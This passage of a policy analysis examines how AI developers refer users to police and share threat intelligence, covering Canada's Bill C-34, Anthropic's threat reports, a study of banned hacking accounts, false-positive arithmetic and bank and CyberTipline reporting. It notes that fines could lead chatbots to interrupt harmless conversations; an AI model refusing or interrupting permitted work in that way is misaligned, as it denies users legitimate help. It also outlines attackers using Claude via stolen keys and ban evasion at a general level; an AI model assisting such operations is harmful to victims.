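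His limit on police use is stricter than the judicial review that Cheon and colleagues propose. If software looking for bioweapons turned up a confession to tax fraud, the police couldn't use the confession at all. But unlike the other two, his design makes companies search their users' conversations. Someone could support such searches for nerve agents and oppose them for threats against a former partner, which his design doesn't cover.

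Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would let companies decide when to notify the police, but require them to publish any criteria they have in digital safety plans, along with the number and circumstances of their notifications. The bill covers AI systems capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship. Geist thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet this definition.

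A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The published counts would be a gain because the eight criteria don't include them, and a company with a narrow rule on paper might still be reporting thousands of people.

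But the bill wouldn't require a company's criteria to be narrow. A company could disclose that it calls the police whenever it sees fit, and the Commission would have to decide whether that counts as a criterion. The disclosure clause also doesn't require human review, limit what companies send, or make them notify users afterwards.

Suppose a user writes that he has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't chosen a date. Under the eight criteria, the company could report him if a reviewer confirmed that he meant it. The NYU framework would probably leave the decision to the company, because the threat isn't clearly imminent. De Mello Barreto's monitoring isn't meant to detect users like him. Bill C-34 would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation and direct him to a crisis service with a human available. Whether the company told the police would depend on its published policy.

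### Where Bill C-34 stands

The Canadian government introduced the bill on 10 June 2026, and the House of Commons debated it in October. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that the House's heritage committee would hold at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in the week of 16 November. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported that only one day of public testimony remained by 5 December, and that the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so Marc Miller, the minister responsible, can largely decide which amendments pass.

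Most of the debate has been about other parts of the bill, especially a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech. Some proposed changes could still affect referrals. Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, reported that OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, asked the committee to make the Commission more independent and to build protection for users' rights into the safety plans. A plan that disclosed a company's criteria for calling the police might then also have to explain how those criteria protect privacy.

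Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's legal statement on the bill, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. That protection would matter more if Parliament later made reports to the police compulsory.

Geist describes a five-year review that would recommend whether to do this. DLA Piper describes a review of the whole Act within three years of it coming into force and every five years after that, so Parliament might return to the question sooner. Neither review would happen soon. A Conservative MP told the House that, by the government's estimates, setting up the regulator and its rules would take 12 to 18 months or longer. Even if the bill passes in early 2027, the first safety plans are unlikely before 2028.

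### Where the three positions part

People who want more reporting, people who want to keep conversations from the police, and people who want a narrow published rule disagree on five points.

Accuracy is disputed because a reviewer has only a transcript from which to tell a planned attack from fiction or a moment of distress. A narrow rule works only if reviewers can recognise descriptions of real preparations. In threat sharing, by contrast, accuracy means correctly identifying whether a domain or account belongs to the attacker.

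They also disagree about incentives. Companies may stay silent to avoid trouble with their users, or report weak cases to avoid blame for the next attack, and publishing a rule doesn't remove either incentive.

Third, users may stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police could read what they write, and it's unclear whether a published rule would reassure them or remind them that their chats are monitored.

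The fourth is independence, or whether a company that regularly helps police and security agencies can still refuse them. This may be a greater concern for threat sharing than for an occasional referral, because sharing can create a lasting relationship with an agency.

Finally, a duty to report could lead companies to search more conversations, to search fewer so that they have less to report, or to build systems whose conversations they cannot read.

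## Whether the information is accurate and useful

A tip helps a government only if it is accurate and arrives in time. Outsiders can check some of what developers publish about organised attackers, but very little about referrals, because OpenAI has published almost nothing about them except a total.

### What Anthropic published in September 2026

Anthropic's latest threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It deals with seven kinds of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and the covert copying of its models by competitors. Anthropic gives most of the groups behind these operations a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

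Anthropic warned that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how often spies or fraudsters turn to Claude. The cases do show what kinds of misuse are possible and what a developer can learn about them.

The amount of detail varies a lot across the seven areas. In several hacking cases, Anthropic listed indicators of compromise. In its five biological cases, it withheld the names of the research institutions and countries because the users were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm. That is a fair reason, but it leaves outsiders least able to check the cases with the greatest possible harm.

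Anthropic also graded its confidence in some of its conclusions. It had high confidence in linking one influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but low confidence that a person trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. An intelligence agency can use such grades to decide how much more work a lead needs before anyone acts on it.

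### From one user's sessions to Russian intelligence

Anthropic's GTG-20006 case shows how a developer can use conversations to name a culprit. Anthropic found a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz" using Claude to build and run much of a hacking operation. The company's investigators could see whom the attacker was spying on and whom they were still only considering as targets. The investigators counted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The attacker was especially interested in military drones and copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts.

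Anthropic then had to identify who was behind the account. The language was one clue, and the targets and working methods fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic also wrote that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting" that linked the attacker to Midnight Blizzard. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Hotel Wi-Fi Pushes Fake Updates to Deliver Surveillance Malware* (2026) explained that the American and British governments attribute that group to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. None of these clues is conclusive by itself, since a freelance hacker working for a Russian client might speak the same language and choose the same targets.

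Part of the operation can be compared with another company's findings. Anthropic reported that the attacker had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach particular travellers. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published on 31 July, described a campaign against hotel networks that had been under way since early May. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. The security company ReliaQuest had described some of the same activity on 23 July. In September, Anthropic noted that Microsoft had reported on the method Anthropic saw.

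This overlap is good evidence that the hotel attacks took place and that Anthropic did not mistake a user's fantasy or a training exercise for real attacks. But according to The Hacker News, the malware in Microsoft's report is called CornFlake, which isn't among the seven malicious tools that Anthropic listed. Security companies often give the same program different names, so Microsoft and Anthropic may still have seen the same software. The overlap on the hotel attacks also doesn't confirm the rest of Anthropic's account, such as the theft of more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

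The two attributions may not be independent either. Anthropic published after Microsoft and drew partly on public reporting, so it may have relied on Microsoft's conclusion that Midnight Blizzard was responsible. A server in both companies' evidence would connect the cases much more firmly than a shared method does.

Even correct indicators may not stay useful for long against this attacker. Anthropic found that the attacker used disposable servers and had automated changing the malware whenever security products recognised it. A file signature from June might therefore match nothing in September. It could still help a ministry discover a break-in from June, which matters if the intruder still has access.

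The list of targets was probably more valuable than the signatures, because a government can warn a drone maker that a foreign spy is studying it. Anthropic did not publish how many targets received a warning or whether any had already found the break-in.

### When the account belongs to someone else

A developer can describe an attack correctly and still connect it to the wrong person. Many attackers use stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software send requests to Claude. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign against European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. In such cases, the account name and payment details belong to the victim of the theft. If Anthropic had simply passed on the account holder's details, the police could have questioned that victim.

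Resellers cause a similar problem. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Only one of these customers was involved in the application.

Investigators who study an organised group for weeks may notice that someone other than the account holder is using an account. A reviewer who has to decide that night whether to report a threat has much less time to do so. If a teenager made the threat from a parent's account, the developer's records would give the police the right address but the parent's name.

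### A study of 832 banned accounts

Selected cases can't show whether AI-assisted hacking is getting worse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study for Anthropic, looked for trends across 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The study left out other banned accounts because they had too little detail about the user's activity to classify.

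They summarized what each account had done and matched the activities to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, combining how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

The researchers added these three parts, so an account can score highly even if one is missing. Traditional risk formulas multiply the parts, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The researchers gave the example of a beginner who accidentally produces a working attack tool while experimenting. Anthropic would want to know that its model had helped to make the tool, even though the user meant no harm. This makes the score useful for finding weak safeguards but a poor guide to which users are dangerous. The researchers also stress that it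 doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. That smaller group had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of methods an account used was a weak guide to risk. The Chinese group behind the espionage campaign of November 2025 scored the maximum of 100, yet it used about as many methods as dozens of medium-risk accounts. A security team could use that finding to decide which alerts to examine first.

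The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second six months.

However, data on banned accounts can't show how common misuse is, because it leaves out attackers whom Anthropic failed to notice and those who used another company's model. The study also doesn't give the total number of Claude users or the number of people whom Anthropic banned by mistake. Such mistakes are likely, because professionals who test a company's defences with its permission do many of the same things as criminals.

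Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the figures they give for this are percentages of the accounts in their sample. They also treat each account as one attacker, so they could count a hacker with several accounts more than once. In a case from the September report, one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news.

The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 attackers use Claude in each half of the year, 670 of them low risk and 330 medium risk or higher. In the first half, Anthropic catches 30% of each group, or 201 and 99 people, so 33% of the banned accounts are in the riskier group. In the second half, it still catches 30% of the low-risk attackers but catches 78% of the others. It bans 201 and 257 people, and the riskier share rises to 56% although the attackers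 haven't changed.

An improvement in detection from 30% to 78% in half a year would be very large, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The researchers also found users asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, which fits a real change in behaviour. But a smaller improvement could explain a good part of the rise, and Anthropic has not published the catch rates needed to work out how much.

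### The dispute over Anthropic's espionage report

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report on Chinese espionage soon after it came out. Anthropic claimed that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work in the campaign, but it published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, suspected that the company had left them out because it didn't want others to check its account. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could.

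Anthropic also had to correct its announcement. It first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. An expert might have found the original number implausible, but only Anthropic had the logs needed to correct it.

The critics were right to ask for indicators, such as the addresses of malicious servers, though these could have resolved only some of their doubts. Anthropic made at least three claims: that the attacks happened, that the Chinese state sponsored them, and that Claude did most of the work. A server's address would let possible victims check the first claim and might give other investigators a lead on the second. It would not help anyone check the third, because a server looks the same whether a person or an AI set it up. Someone would have to read the attackers' sessions to check that claim.

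Anthropic has good reasons not to publish those sessions, because they could identify victims and teach other attackers. It could instead let an independent expert read them under a confidentiality agreement, much as auditors read a company's private accounts. The expert could then confirm or dispute the 80 to 90 percent figure.

The September 2026 report answers part of the criticism. It includes indicators for many of its cases, and sources outside Anthropic support some of its findings. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The project's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. In another case, a surveillance system that someone was building with Claude closely resembled a product in a leaked brochure, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories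 had described in 2023.

Reports of influence operations are easier to check than reports of hacking, because propagandists have to publish their work. Anthropic found a post by the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa that matched text from Claude word for word. The post is public, but only Anthropic can confirm that Claude wrote the text first.

Claims about how much of the work AI did are still as hard to check as they were in 2025. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all of the work in one large data theft, and readers have to take its word for this. Press coverage doesn't necessarily help with this. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarised the findings without quoting any outside expert who had examined them.

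OpenAI's February 2026 report, which described the plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, has similar strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI compared what the user wrote about covert operations with what had appeared online. For example, the user described spreading false news that a Chinese dissident had died, and such rumours had circulated in 2023. Outsiders can find the rumours, but they can't read the conversations or check OpenAI's grounds for linking the user to Chinese law enforcement. Both companies' reports are therefore more reliable about events that left traces elsewhere than about what happened only inside a chat.

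### Whether shared findings change anything

There is some direct evidence that threat sharing between companies works. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who kept returning to its service after bans, and the tip led Anthropic to find and remove an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. The benefit was probably small, since Anthropic put the operation in the lowest of six categories for reach and found that it had not influenced any real people.

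Most of the other influence operations in the report also drew little or no genuine interest. Anthropic suggests that this is partly because it stopped some of them early. That may be true, but propaganda often fails without intervention, and nobody can observe how many readers a fake news site would have had if Anthropic had left it alone.

A ban by one developer can also stop an operator only briefly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and it shared its findings with authorities and other AI companies. The operator was back within days and began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. This supports sharing the findings, because those companies could look for the same operator. It also shows that an operation reported as "disrupted" may have been interrupted for only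 a few days.

The best measures of the information's usefulness to governments would be how many victims it helped them warn, how many servers it helped them seize and how often they already had it. Developers' reports contain almost nothing on these. Agencies may want to keep such details secret, but they could publish yearly totals without exposing any investigation.

### What OpenAI's 200 referrals leave out

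OpenAI wrote on 30 October that its 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo pointed out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

To support its claim, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Even if both referrals prevented a murder, they reveal little about the other 198 or more referrals, because OpenAI chose which ones to mention. Police may have found a loaded gun in half of those cases, or they may have found people who posed no threat, such as novelists.

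OpenAI publishes much more precise figures about other disclosures. For the first half of 2026, its transparency page gives the exact number of CyberTipline reports it made and of the pieces of content in them (126,226). The company can clearly count what it sends to the authorities.

The first of OpenAI's promised safety reports may give a fuller account. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, described its subject as violence prevention. It will cover the second half of 2026 and, according to Rijo, include "relevant data" and anonymised examples. But OpenAI has not committed itself to particular figures. To judge whether its referrals are accurate, the public would need at least these:

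- How many people used ChatGPT in the period, and how many of them the software flagged for possible violence.
- How many flagged users a person reviewed, and how many of those OpenAI referred, by country and type of threat.
- How many referrals the police considered credible, and how many they dropped or couldn't trace to anyone.
- How many referrals led to an arrest, a conviction, the seizure of a weapon or an offer of help, and how many led only to a needless visit.
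- How many people who carried out attacks had used ChatGPT beforehand without a referral, and whether the software or a reviewer had missed them.
- How long it took for a worrying message to reach the police.

OpenAI already has the information for the first two items. It would need help from the police for most of the rest.

### Why a good detector still accuses many harmless people

Very few people are planning an attack, so even an excellent classifier will mostly flag people who aren't. A calculation illustrates the size of the problem, though all of its numbers are assumptions and none comes from OpenAI.

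Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users and that 100 of them are preparing an attack. A classifier flags 90% of the attackers and one in 10,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then check every flag, confirming 80% of the flagged attackers and clearing 99.9% of the harmless people who were flagged.

| Stage | Attackers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot | 100 | almost 1 billion |
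| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 |
| Referred to the police | 72 | about 100 |

After the first stage, only about one flagged user in 1,100 is an attacker, so a company that sent every flag straight to the police would overwhelm them with false alarms. Human review makes the referrals far more accurate, but about 100 of the 172 people the company refers are still harmless. The company also misses 28 attackers, ten because the classifier never flagged them and 18 because the reviewers cleared them.

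The total is close to OpenAI's figure for one quarter, but the match doesn't support either number, because different assumptions give very different totals. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 10 attackers among the users | 7 | 100 | 7% |
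| 1,000 attackers among the users | 720 | 100 | 88% |
| Classifier catches 99% of attackers | 79 | 100 | 44% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 1 user in 100,000 | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| Reviewers clear 99% of harmless people | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |

The last row is the most worrying. Reviewers who clear 99% of harmless people send the police to ten times as many of them as reviewers who clear 99.9%, though the two rates sound almost equally good. A tired or overloaded team could easily slip from the higher rate to the lower. Reducing false flags also improves the accuracy of referrals much more than catching the last few attackers does.

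The same calculation can estimate the effect of a lower referral threshold. Suppose that reviewers become more cautious after a massacre and refer 95% of the flagged attackers, but clear only 99% of the harmless people. They would refer about 86 attackers and 1,000 harmless people. That is about 14 more attackers and 900 more harmless people than in the original example, or roughly 65 more harmless people for each extra attacker.

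Some people would accept 65 awkward police visits to stop one killing, but that ratio holds only if the police stop every attacker referred to them. If they stop only one in five, there are more than 300 needless referrals for each extra attack prevented. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what officers do when they arrive, which a developer doesn't control.

The example simplifies by dividing everyone into attackers and harmless people. Someone who would never have attacked anybody may still be stalking an ex-girlfriend or need urgent psychiatric help, and a visit could do some good. Someone else may be undecided about attacking, and if the police arrest that person, nobody will know whether they would have gone through with it.

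Tumbler Ridge shows that a developer can miss attackers both when detecting accounts and when deciding which ones to refer. OpenAI chose not to refer the shooter's first account, and its software missed her second. If OpenAI counted only its referrals, its figures would include neither mistake.

This problem is less severe in threat sharing, because investigators can often test a file to see what it does. They may still confuse a legitimate security tester with a criminal, but they usually have weeks of activity to examine and can check the evidence with another company before they name anyone.

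### What police make of the tips

No police force appears to have published an assessment of whether referrals from AI developers are useful in general. The closest thing is one officer's opinion of the case of the Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, the officer read the messages, saw signs of rehearsal and planning, and did not think the man was just venting.

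The referral was more useful than its contents alone would suggest, because it led officers to a witness. They visited the woman to check that she was safe, and the messages she had saved gave the police evidence besides the chats.

It is less clear how close the man was to killing anyone. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that his lawyer later said he owned no guns, despite what he had told ChatGPT about buying weapons. The charges carried up to 25 years in prison, but his plea agreement spared him both prison and a felony record. The plea confirms that he stalked and threatened her, which OpenAI's reviewers had good reason to fear, but not that he would have carried out the plan.

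Timing is also a concern. The man wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month, and 박 dates the conversation to March. If that date is right, his deadline had passed more than a month before the sheriff's office received the messages in May. The tip still helped, but it would have come too late if he had meant what he wrote.

凤凰网 reported that the officer's file contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Rijo reported that the Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes the same complaint about his client's case. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

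A chatbot's reply can change the meaning of a user's message. If ChatGPT had offered to continue a crime story, "I'll wait for her in the car park" could be the next line of the story. If it had urged the user to call a crisis line, the same words would look much more alarming. Police who receive only the user's messages have to guess which happened, or get a court order for the rest. Leaving out the replies may still protect some of the user's privacy, and the narrow rule Cheon and colleagues propose would have companies send as little as possible.

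Police forces could tell developers how each referral turned out, for example by filling in a short form on whether officers found the person, whether the threat seemed credible and what officers did next. OpenAI's reviewers could then learn from their mistakes. Without this feedback, a reviewer who refers 50 people may never find out whether four or 40 of them were dangerous.

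## Whether companies report too much or too little

AI developers have a reason to report weak cases. Their reviewers may have to explain in court why they cleared someone who later killed, but may never learn that they mistakenly referred a harmless novelist to the police. Developers also have reasons not to report.

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a user is really planning an attack. If the company stays silent and the danger is real, it loses L, mostly in damages, legal fees and lost customers. If it refers someone harmless, it loses C, mostly in staff time. A company that considers only its own costs reports the user when

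p × L > (1 − p) × C

which means that it reports whenever p is above C / (C + L). Assume that L is $10 million and C is $10,000. The threshold is then 10,000 / 10,010,000, or about 0.1%, so the company would report someone it was almost 99.9% sure was harmless.

The formula leaves out the harm to a wrongly reported person because the company doesn't bear it. If police handcuff the novelist in front of his children, C stays the same unless he sues, complains publicly or cancels his subscription. He may not know whom to blame, since none of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues audited promises to tell users about a referral.

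The formula also leaves out whether a referral does any good. A company escapes most of the blame once it has told the police, even if they do nothing. Suppose instead that the calculation included everybody's costs, with a life valued at $10 million and the harm of a needless police visit at $50,000, and that police stop one in five of the attackers referred to them. Referring a real attacker would then be worth $2 million on average and a needless referral would cost $60,000, so the right threshold would be about 2.9%. That is still low, but it's nearly 30 times the company's own threshold.

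Laws can move the company's threshold in either direction. All the amounts in this table are assumptions.

| Change | C | L | Company reports above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10 million | 0.1% |
| Immunity from lawsuits over mistaken reports | $1,000 | $10 million | 0.01% |
| Heavy fines for missed cases | $10,000 | $100 million | 0.01% |
| Compensation of $50,000 for each person wrongly reported | $60,000 | $10 million | 0.6% |
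| Immunity from lawsuits over missed cases | $10,000 | $100,000 | 9.1% |

Immunity therefore increases reporting when it protects companies that report in good faith, and reduces it when it protects companies that stay silent.

Heavy fines can also make human review pointless. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, reviewers cleared 99,900 harmless people and, by mistake, 18 attackers, so each person they cleared had about a 1 in 5,500 chance of being an attacker. With C at $10,000, the company would report those people anyway once L passed about $55 million.

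OpenAI's total of just over 200 referrals in a quarter suggests that its threshold is far above 0.1%. The company may expect to lose less from a missed case than the example assumes, or more from a needless report. Its managers may also care about the people they report, which the model does not include.

### Banks and the boy who cried wolf

American banks have faced similar incentives for decades. They must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when a transaction looks like money laundering or certain other crimes. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, pointed out that the government fines banks for failing to report suspicious transactions but never for reporting innocent ones. This encourages defensive over-reporting, in which banks report even weak cases to avoid fines.

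Takáts, then an economist at Princeton, argued that heavier fines can produce more reports but less information. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, ten of which are laundering, and its checks are right 90% of the time. The checks mark 108 transfers as suspicious, including nine of the ten laundering cases. The simple threshold model then gives three outcomes, depending on how much a missed case costs the bank compared with a needless report.

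| Cost of a missed case | Threshold | Transfers reported | Share that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a needless report | 9.1% | 0 | none reported |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 108 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0% |

Fines for failing to report suspicious transfers help investigators only when they are moderate. If the fine is small, a bank doesn't report even the transfers it finds suspicious. If the fine is very large, the bank reports every transfer, and investigators learn nothing new.

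In Takáts's full model, the government investigates more harmful crimes more intensively, so it is more likely to discover what a bank missed. Fines should therefore be lower for more harmful crimes, or banks will start reporting everything. AI developers could also start reporting everything, even without a new law. After a mass shooting, police and lawyers now look for the attacker's chats, so a developer is more likely to be held liable for a case it missed.

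The theory assumes that a report can't convey how strong the bank's suspicion was. This is less of a problem for a developer that sends the police a few referrals and honestly states how confident it is in each. But a company worried about lawsuits may not want to put in writing that it thought a threat was probably real.

Takáts used American data from 1996 to 2004 as evidence. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' yearly filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. The fall fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. FinCEN provided better support in 2005, when it warned that banks were filing reports whether or not they found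 a transaction suspicious.

Evidence from Italy, by contrast, suggests that pressure from the authorities produced useful information. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones, so some of those banks had apparently been reporting too little. An inspector can also look at how a bank makes its decisions, while a fine for a missed case punishes only the outcome.

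American banks and other financial firms now file far more reports than they did when Takáts wrote. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and more than $1.3 billion in penalties in one year. The reports clearly have some value. In 2025, 11.7% of the tax authority's new criminal investigations began with a report from a bank or another business covered by the law, usually a suspicious activity report. The FBI arrested 5,957 people it could link to such reports, though the reports didn't necessarily lead to the arrests.

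Investigators can get value from so many reports because they can search them later. A weak report about a small transfer may sit unread for three years and then help connect two suspects. The person it describes usually never notices. Police have to act on a referral about violence within days, often by sending officers to someone's home, so a weak one does more harm and is less likely to become useful later. Police could also keep weak referrals in a searchable database, but it would contain people's most disturbing private thoughts.

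Takáts proposed lower fines, a fee for each report, and a "safe harbor" during which regulators would not fine banks with a good reporting record. A fee would make little sense for threats to life, because it might discourage a report that could save someone. A safe harbor suits AI developers better. A law could protect a company that followed a sound published rule, even if a user it cleared went on to attack someone.

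### What happened to the CyberTipline

AI developers already send large numbers of child abuse reports to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, April 2024) described the system from the perspectives of online platforms, the police and NCMEC. It found that many platforms sent low-quality reports and that NCMEC had struggled to introduce technology that would help police sort them.

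Police had more reports than they could investigate and couldn't tell which ones mattered. In an article for Lawfare, the researchers wrote that officers spent time on reports they should have set aside and overlooked others that seemed minor. Two reports, each about one uploaded picture, can look the same even if only one uploader is abusing a child at home.

Online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after Congress extended the reporting duty to cover it, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC thinks the new figure reflects more realistically how many children are trafficked online. It may be right, since companies previously had no duty to report trafficking, but the total would also have risen if companies had filed many reports just to protect themselves.

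The quality of reports has improved somewhat. NCMEC labels a report "informational" if it contains too little for police to act on or concerns an image that has already gone viral. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* puts the informational share at about 50% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, though it adds that better reports were not the only reason for the fall. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counted 21.3 million reports in 2025. More than 10% of those from companies still lacked the information needed to work out where the offence happened.

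Several AI companies were among the worst reporters. X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and over 90% of them initially contained too little information about the user for police to use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). X.AI later resent them with more detail. Companies choose what to put in a report, so they can meet the legal duty with very little effort by sending an almost empty one. The threshold model doesn't account for this problem because it treats every report as equally informative.

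### A million false alarms at Amazon

Amazon provides the clearest example of over-reporting. Before training its AI models, the company scanned billions of files from the public web for known abuse images, and in 2025 it reported 1,098,047 possible matches to NCMEC. People then checked the matches, and Amazon's *CSAM transparency report 2025* states that 99.60% were false positives and only 4,376 were real. Amazon withdrew the false positives.

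That is about 250 false reports for every correct one. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying the company deliberately used "an over-inclusive threshold" for scanning. Amazon believed it had over-reported to avoid missing anything. The model predicts this over-reporting when a company loses almost nothing by filing an automated report but could face a scandal if it misses one. No customer could complain either, because the files came from the web.

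Even the correct reports were no use to police, because none named a suspect or a location. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* gives the company's defence, which is that it told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable and used a separate channel to keep them from diluting its other reports. The separate channel was sensible, but NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

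The reports misled the public about the amount of AI-generated abuse material. Companies ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Amazon filed 380,000 of those, and none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Newspapers and politicians nevertheless took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. A 2026 paper by Kale and colleagues repeated the mistake, citing more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for the same six months.

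Public embarrassment seems to have worked quickly. In April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley published NCMEC's complaints about eight companies and demanded answers. By August, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon was having people confirm such matches before it reported them, and NCMEC said all eight companies had improved. In the model, Grassley had raised C by publicly embarrassing companies that sent bad reports.

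### Better detection or over-reporting

OpenAI's reports to the CyberTipline have also risen sharply. The figures for early 2024 come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) and the later ones from OpenAI.

| | January–June 2024 | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 947 | 75,027 | 126,597 |
| Pieces of content reported | 3,252 | 74,559 | 126,226 |

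The number of reports from OpenAI rose 79-fold in the first year, but the number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold. The average report went from more than three pieces of content to about one, so much of the increase in reports came from putting less content in each. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* says several reports can concern one user or one image and the count includes follow-up reports, so the total of 75,027 reports is not a count of offenders.

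A 23-fold increase still needs explaining. ChatGPT gained many users over that year, and OpenAI may have become better at finding illegal material. The higher fines that Congress introduced in May 2024 may also have made the company more cautious. The totals alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The number of confirmed cases could. Suppose that a company files 1,000 reports one year, of which 500 prove correct, and 10,000 the next.

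| Correct reports in the second year | Correct share of the 9,000 extra reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | Better detection, or more crime |
| 2,000 | 17% | A mixture |
| 550 | 0.6% | Mostly over-reporting |

In the middle row, the company has found 1,500 more real cases and created 7,500 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many reports the police can handle.

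OpenAI doesn't publish such figures. It wasn't on NCMEC's list of companies that filed at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the location in more than half of them. This is a modest sign in its favour, but it shows only that many of its reports were reasonably complete. Its use of hash-matching doesn't rule out false alarms either, because Amazon's came from hash-matching with loose settings.

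The test is much harder to apply to threats of violence than to pictures, which a trained person can usually identify as legal or illegal. Nobody can tell from a referral whether the user would have attacked someone, especially if the police visited him first.

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms expects the fines in Canada's Bill C-34 to make chatbot companies send the police "false positives". The model supports this prediction only if companies are fined for missed referrals, but the bill would punish them for failing to interrupt a dangerous conversation, not for failing to report it to the police. The fines are therefore more likely to make chatbots interrupt too many harmless conversations, such as those with crime writers.

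### Reasons to overstate a threat

When a developer shares threat intelligence, it chooses which hackers and propagandists to write about and how to describe them. If it exaggerates, it risks little more than criticism from security experts.

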